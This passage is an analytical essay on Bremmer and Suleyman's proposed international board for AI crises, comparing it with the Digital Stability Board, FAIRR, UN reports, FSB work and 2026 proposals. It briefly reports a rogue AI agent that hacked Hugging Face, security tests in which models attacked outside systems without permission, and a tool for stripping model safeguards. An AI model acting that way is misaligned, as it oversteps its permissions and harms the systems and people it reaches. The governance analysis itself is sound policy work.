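One objection is that Bremmer and Suleyman copy a body that governs by persuasion but give their board the power to issue orders, without the treaty, courts or inspectors that such a power needs. One World Trust came close to this criticism when it called enforcement a weakness of too many international treaties, but it did not discuss the removal power. The best reply is that the board need not enforce anything itself. Each member could pass a law that requires hosting sites to remove any model on the board's list within a day, unless that member's government objects. States would keep their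 veto, but removal would be much faster because it would not have to wait for them to negotiate. This would make the power workable among willing countries, but it would not bind a government that refused to take part, so it would not achieve the governance without gaps that Bremmer and Suleyman demand.

Maas and Villalobos note that few people had proposed emergency-response bodies for AI, so few had criticised them. They suggest one possible criticism, that responding after deployment could prove very difficult or far too slow. They have in mind an AI system with the wrong goals, but the hypothetical case shows the same problem with people misusing an ordinary model. Bremmer and Suleyman do want the board to prevent crises as well as respond to them, and they want developers to prove that their systems are safe. Responding after deployment also works for models that stay on a company's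 servers, but the objection is largely right for open-weight models. The most useful power would be to require tests before release, including tests of modified versions, or to make developers give a small group access first. Bremmer and Suleyman call for safety testing and licensing but assign them to other, unnamed mechanisms.

Critics have also worried about capture, and One World Trust asked for a detailed plan to protect the independence of all the proposed bodies. Howard, whose argument Maas and Villalobos summarise, objects more generally that central control over advanced AI would favour the laboratories that are already powerful, as well as criminals willing to steal models. Neither critic mentions that the removal power makes this problem worse, because companies that sell access to closed models would be advising the board on whether to ban the free open-weight models they compete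 with.

Bremmer and Suleyman can reply that the board needs the companies' knowledge and that governments would still make the final decisions. The first point is persuasive. The second is less so, because Bremmer wrote in 2025 about American "national champions" that profit from close ties to their government, and a company with such ties can pursue its interests through a state's vote. It would be safer to let companies submit evidence and answer questions but exclude them from any decision to remove a model, and to have the board publish their submissions unless doing so would be dangerous.

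Bremmer and Suleyman do not say how to limit the censorship they accept. Open-weight models have benefits that a cautious board might undervalue. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek's R1 let outside researchers do safety work on a nearly state-of-the-art model. Udinmwen (2026), in *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach*, reports that a Chinese open-weight model helped contain a rogue OpenAI agent that had hacked Hugging Face, while the US government was considering banning such models. Experts also disagree about models whose safeguards have been removed. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed a popular tool for removing safeguards, told Stokel-Walker that it merely turns a model into "an answering machine".

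Free speech is a further concern. An article in Lawfare warns democracies about China's efforts to shape global AI rules, because China already strictly censors the internet. The concern also applies to the board, though the article doesn't discuss it, because Bremmer and Suleyman want China inside the regimes they propose and count "toxic misinformation" among AI's dangers. A board with a loose definition of danger could come under pressure to remove a model because of its output about a government.

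The board's power to remove models from the internet would be best kept very narrow. A treaty could limit it to models that give substantial help with weapons capable of mass killing, require the board to publish its reasons as far as safety allows, and let developers appeal to independent judges. With those limits, removing a model would be easier to defend than most online censorship, because it would target a capability and not an opinion. Removals would still restrict some legitimate research, and researchers could fairly complain whenever equally capable models stayed online.

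## Similar proposals and what has happened since 2023

The idea of copying the Financial Stability Board (FSB) to govern technology is older than the 2023 essay. Robert Fay of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposed a Digital Stability Board in 2019. The Global Solutions Initiative, a policy network that advises the G20, published a fuller version in 2021. Fay's main concern was online platforms such as Google and Facebook, although the board would also deal with AI. He compared the platforms to the banks that expanded across borders under light regulation before the 2008 crisis. The G20 had created the FSB in response to that crisis, and he wanted it to create a similar body for the digital economy.

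### Two designs with more procedure

Fay described how his board would work in more detail than Bremmer and Suleyman described theirs. A plenary would meet at least once a year to set goals and priorities. Governments, regulators, standard-setters, civil society groups and the platforms would take part and form working groups that reported to the plenary and ultimately to the G20. An early working group would write common standards for handling data, because standards can fill a gap until laws are passed and are often written into those laws.

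The Digital Stability Board would then monitor whether countries applied the standards. It would also run peer reviews of the platforms, whereas the FSB's peer reviews examine its member governments. To assess risks, it would need access to the platforms' data and algorithms. Fay expected the platforms to resist but pointed out that regulators already get comparable access in finance and pharmaceuticals. He did not explain how a body without a treaty would get this access. National regulators would presumably have to demand it under their own laws.

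The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank that former Google chief Eric Schmidt founded, applied the same model to generative AI. SCSP's *The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)*, a memo from around the time of the essay, credits Fay with leading the way. The forum would try to stop criminals and terrorists from misusing AI, limit serious social harms such as discrimination, and settle disputes when one state's use of AI infringes on another's sovereignty. Its members would be the G20 countries and any other state with a large AI developer, such as the United Arab Emirates. SCSP wanted China to join, partly to keep it from organising a rival group with rules hostile to American interests.

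Large developers would be full voting members too. Bremmer has said that companies should not get equal votes, and SCSP applied that principle by proposing that states together have twice as many votes as companies. Each state's share would depend on how many large developers it had, with a minimum of one vote.

Suppose the members are the G20's 19 countries and the United Arab Emirates, and 16 companies qualify: ten American, four Chinese, one French and one Emirati. If each company has one vote, the states share 32 votes. The United States gets ten, China gets four, and the other 18 states get one each. If American companies vote with their government, they control 20 of the 48 votes, while China and its companies have eight. The formula keeps governments ahead of companies, but it gives most countries very little influence. It could also reward a government if its country's largest developer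 split in two.

| | Digital Stability Board | FAIRR | Geotechnology Stability Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | G20 | G20, with other states that have large developers | Not specified |
| Decisions | Plenary and working groups | Weighted votes | Not specified |
| Companies | Join working groups and undergo peer review | Full members with a third of the votes | Direct contact, but membership unclear |
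| Pressure on governments | Monitoring of whether they apply standards | Peer review, with a risk of losing investment | Orders to remove models |
| Emergency powers | None listed | None listed | Can take dangerous models offline |

Neither Fay's Digital Stability Board nor SCSP's FAIRR would require a treaty, so governments could set up either body fairly quickly. The Digital Stability Board could write standards for sites that host open-weight models, and FAIRR's members might treat a country that ignored such standards as a risky place to do business. But neither body would have an emergency team or the authority to order a model's removal, so neither would be much help in the first week after a dangerous open-weight model was released. Bremmer and Suleyman recognized this problem but did not work out how to solve it.

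### The idea at the United Nations

Bremmer and Suleyman's next joint proposal was for a scientific panel, the least contentious of their three regimes. In October 2023 they and five others, including Schmidt and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline through the Carnegie Endowment. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) called for experts from around the world to report regularly on what AI could do, where it was heading and how dangerous it was. The panel would start as a "purely fact-finding exercise" and avoid acquiring regulatory authority.

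The October panel was much weaker than the one Suleyman had described on PBS in August, which would have been able to enter laboratories and audit their models. It would protect companies' intellectual property so that they felt comfortable sharing information. Suleyman and colleagues hoped it would lead to further cooperation, but their outline did not mention a crisis body.

The technoprudential idea reached the UN that December. The secretary-general had appointed Bremmer to the 38-member UN AI Advisory Body. Its interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023), suggested "a techno-prudential model, akin to the macro-prudential framework" that central banks use, to protect against AI risks to global stability, and added that such a model must rest on human rights principles. The members did not have to endorse every point, and the report does not name whoever suggested the phrase. Bremmer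 is the obvious candidate, since he and Suleyman had introduced the term four months earlier.

The UN AI Advisory Body's interim report also included a task similar to the board's crisis role. Its list of 15 possible tasks for international bodies included an emergency response capacity with "off-switches and other stabilization measures". The advisory body did not explain what an off-switch would be or who would control it. It estimated that governments might need 36 months to set up this capacity, but three years later they have not done so.

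The UN AI Advisory Body was more cautious in the final version of *Governing AI for Humanity*, published in September 2024, than in the earlier version. Bremmer was one of the final report's two rapporteurs. The word "techno-prudential" does not appear in its executive summary or its discussion of a future AI agency. That discussion cites the FSB as an example of a body that encourages compliance without a treaty and coordinates efforts to spot worldwide risks. The members thought AI might eventually need a similar institution, and they listed emergency response among the things a future agency could do.

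The UN AI Advisory Body decided not to recommend an agency with powers of monitoring and enforcement yet. It wrote that the case for one "has not been made thus far", and that governments had shown little appetite for an expensive new organisation. But it also warned that if governments waited for a threat to emerge, any response might come too late. It therefore proposed that scientists watch for danger signs, such as AI systems that nobody could control or trace back to an owner. Early warning is useful, but it does not give anyone the means to act.

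The advisory body recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, and the General Assembly created versions of both in August 2025. Under the original recommendation, governments could use the dialogue to share AI incidents that had overwhelmed their own agencies. That would help them learn from a crisis afterwards, but an occasional meeting cannot manage one as it happens, and the panel's job is to assess evidence. No other international body has taken on the board's crisis role. The national AI safety institutes test models and exchange findings, but governments have not put them in charge of a joint emergency response.

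### What the FSB did about AI in 2026

The FSB has done more of the work proposed for the board than the UN has, though only for the financial system. In April 2026 it began collecting information from its members about Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find flaws in software and so might help attackers break into banks. Claims Journal's *Global Financial Watchdog to Share Insights on Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that FSB members discussed the model that week. Some feared that financial systems outside the United States were at a disadvantage because they had little access to it. Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada, who heads the FSB's risk-monitoring committee, promised to share what was available and said there was no immediate crisis.

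A month later, Anthropic was preparing to brief G20 finance ministries and central banks on the weaknesses Mythos was finding, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is briefing the Financial Stability Board*. Andrew Bailey, the FSB's chair and governor of the Bank of England, had asked for the briefing. Bremmer and Suleyman wanted their board to have this kind of direct contact with developers, and the FSB arranged it without new powers. But the briefing depended on Anthropic's cooperation, because the FSB could not make a company hand over information about a model.

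In June the FSB (2026) published a draft of 12 "sound practices" for financial firms that use AI. Four cover how a firm as a whole governs its use of AI, six cover the risks at each stage of developing and using an AI system, and two cover cyber risks and outside suppliers. The FSB's slides for a July event, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), describe the practices as a reference mainly for boards and senior managers. The practices are not an international standard. The FSB also acknowledged that it had not designed them for the new risks from the most advanced models, although some of the practices would help with those risks.

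The final version came out in October, according to the FSB's *Financial Innovation* page. The FSB went from draft to final text in four months, which is fast for an organisation whose members took years to implement its rules for money market funds. The practices are easier to agree on because no government has to change its laws. Basar (2026) reports in *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* that adopting AI safely will stay on the FSB's agenda next year because the technology is changing so quickly.

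Bailey went further in an August letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors. He warned that risks from advanced AI "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*). According to the FSB (2026), he saw cyberattacks as the most immediate concern and asked governments to prioritize the safe release of models.

Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*, adds that Bailey wanted firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms". Macroprudential regulators look for this kind of shared weakness. The letter followed security tests at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute in which models targeted outside computer systems without permission. Those incidents involved several developers and at least two countries, but no international body was responsible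 for coordinating a response.

The FSB promised to look at what else it could do "within its mandate and expertise", but that mandate is narrow. Its members supervise banks, insurers and markets, but most have no say over when an AI company releases a model. Bailey could therefore only ask governments to act. The 12 practices apply to firms that use AI, not to the companies that build the most powerful models. A bank could follow all of them and still go offline if an attacker used AI to break into its cloud provider.

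Other dangers are further from the FSB's remit. Financial regulators would notice an attack on hospitals if it disrupted insurance or payments, but they don't know how to restore hospital systems. They have even less to offer if a model helps someone make a biological weapon. A new board would add least in finance, where the FSB already gathers and shares warnings, and most where no comparable network of regulators exists.

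### New proposals in 2026

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Suleyman and now runs Google's AI laboratory, also looked to finance for a model, but chose a different institution. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* that in July 2026 he proposed a US-led AI standards body based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that polices American brokerage firms under government oversight. The firms fund it, and it can fine or expel them. AI laboratories would likewise fund Hassabis's body, which would vet the most advanced models before release and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if those models became too dangerous.

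Hassabis's body would vet models before release, a power that Bremmer and Suleyman's board lacks. As a national body, it would also be easier to set up, because the United States could give it legal force without waiting for other countries. However, it would have little power over a Chinese developer that put an open-weight model online. It would also depend on funding from the companies it judged, including Hassabis's own employer, so government oversight would have to be strong enough to prevent regulatory capture.

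OpenAI has proposed a global body that the United States would lead and China would join. Its membership is closer to Bremmer and Suleyman's plans, which also require both countries. But Bremmer and Suleyman wanted a third party to police the limits that the two countries agreed on. China has little reason to accept safety decisions from a body led by its main rival, particularly one that an American AI company suggested.

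The British government wants to start with an agreement. In November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four subjects for it: human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. Companies would have to supply much of the information, since they usually learn about a model's faults first. The compact would not be an institution, so governments would still have to decide who carries out the checks and what happens when a model fails one.

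The G20 is a promising place to make that decision, since both the United States and China belong to it. But Britain would be asking other countries for commitments before it has a dedicated AI law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants to agree on international principles first, whereas with the FSB, national powers came first.

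American policy limits all of these plans. In November, Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026) quoted President Donald Trump as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they did not leave the United States far behind China. Later that month, he told foreign leaders that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

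Those two statements leave some room for agreement. The FSB prepared its sound practices for the American presidency of the G20, and Michelle Bowman, a senior Federal Reserve official, chaired the committee responsible for them. The administration therefore seems willing to support voluntary guidance, at least in finance. Hassabis's plan might appeal to it because the United States would be in charge and the industry would pay, but compulsory vetting could look like the regulation Trump opposes. Britain can probably get American support for general principles more easily than for binding checks. A board that could order Washington to remove a model would be even harder to reconcile with Trump's position.

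### Bremmer and Suleyman since the essay

Bremmer and Suleyman have not developed their proposal for the board further, though neither appears to have publicly withdrawn it. Bremmer still argues for international oversight of AI, most recently in his 2026 call for a "global referee". He did not use his prominent role at the UN to secure a recommendation for a crisis body. That does not prove he changed his mind, because the final report represented a majority consensus, and individual members did not have to agree with all of it.

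Suleyman left Inflection in 2024 to run the consumer AI business at Microsoft, one of the large companies the board would have to deal with. His best-documented contribution to the plan since the essay is still the October 2023 proposal for a panel with no regulatory authority. Neither he nor Bremmer has published answers to the questions the essay left open about how the board would work.
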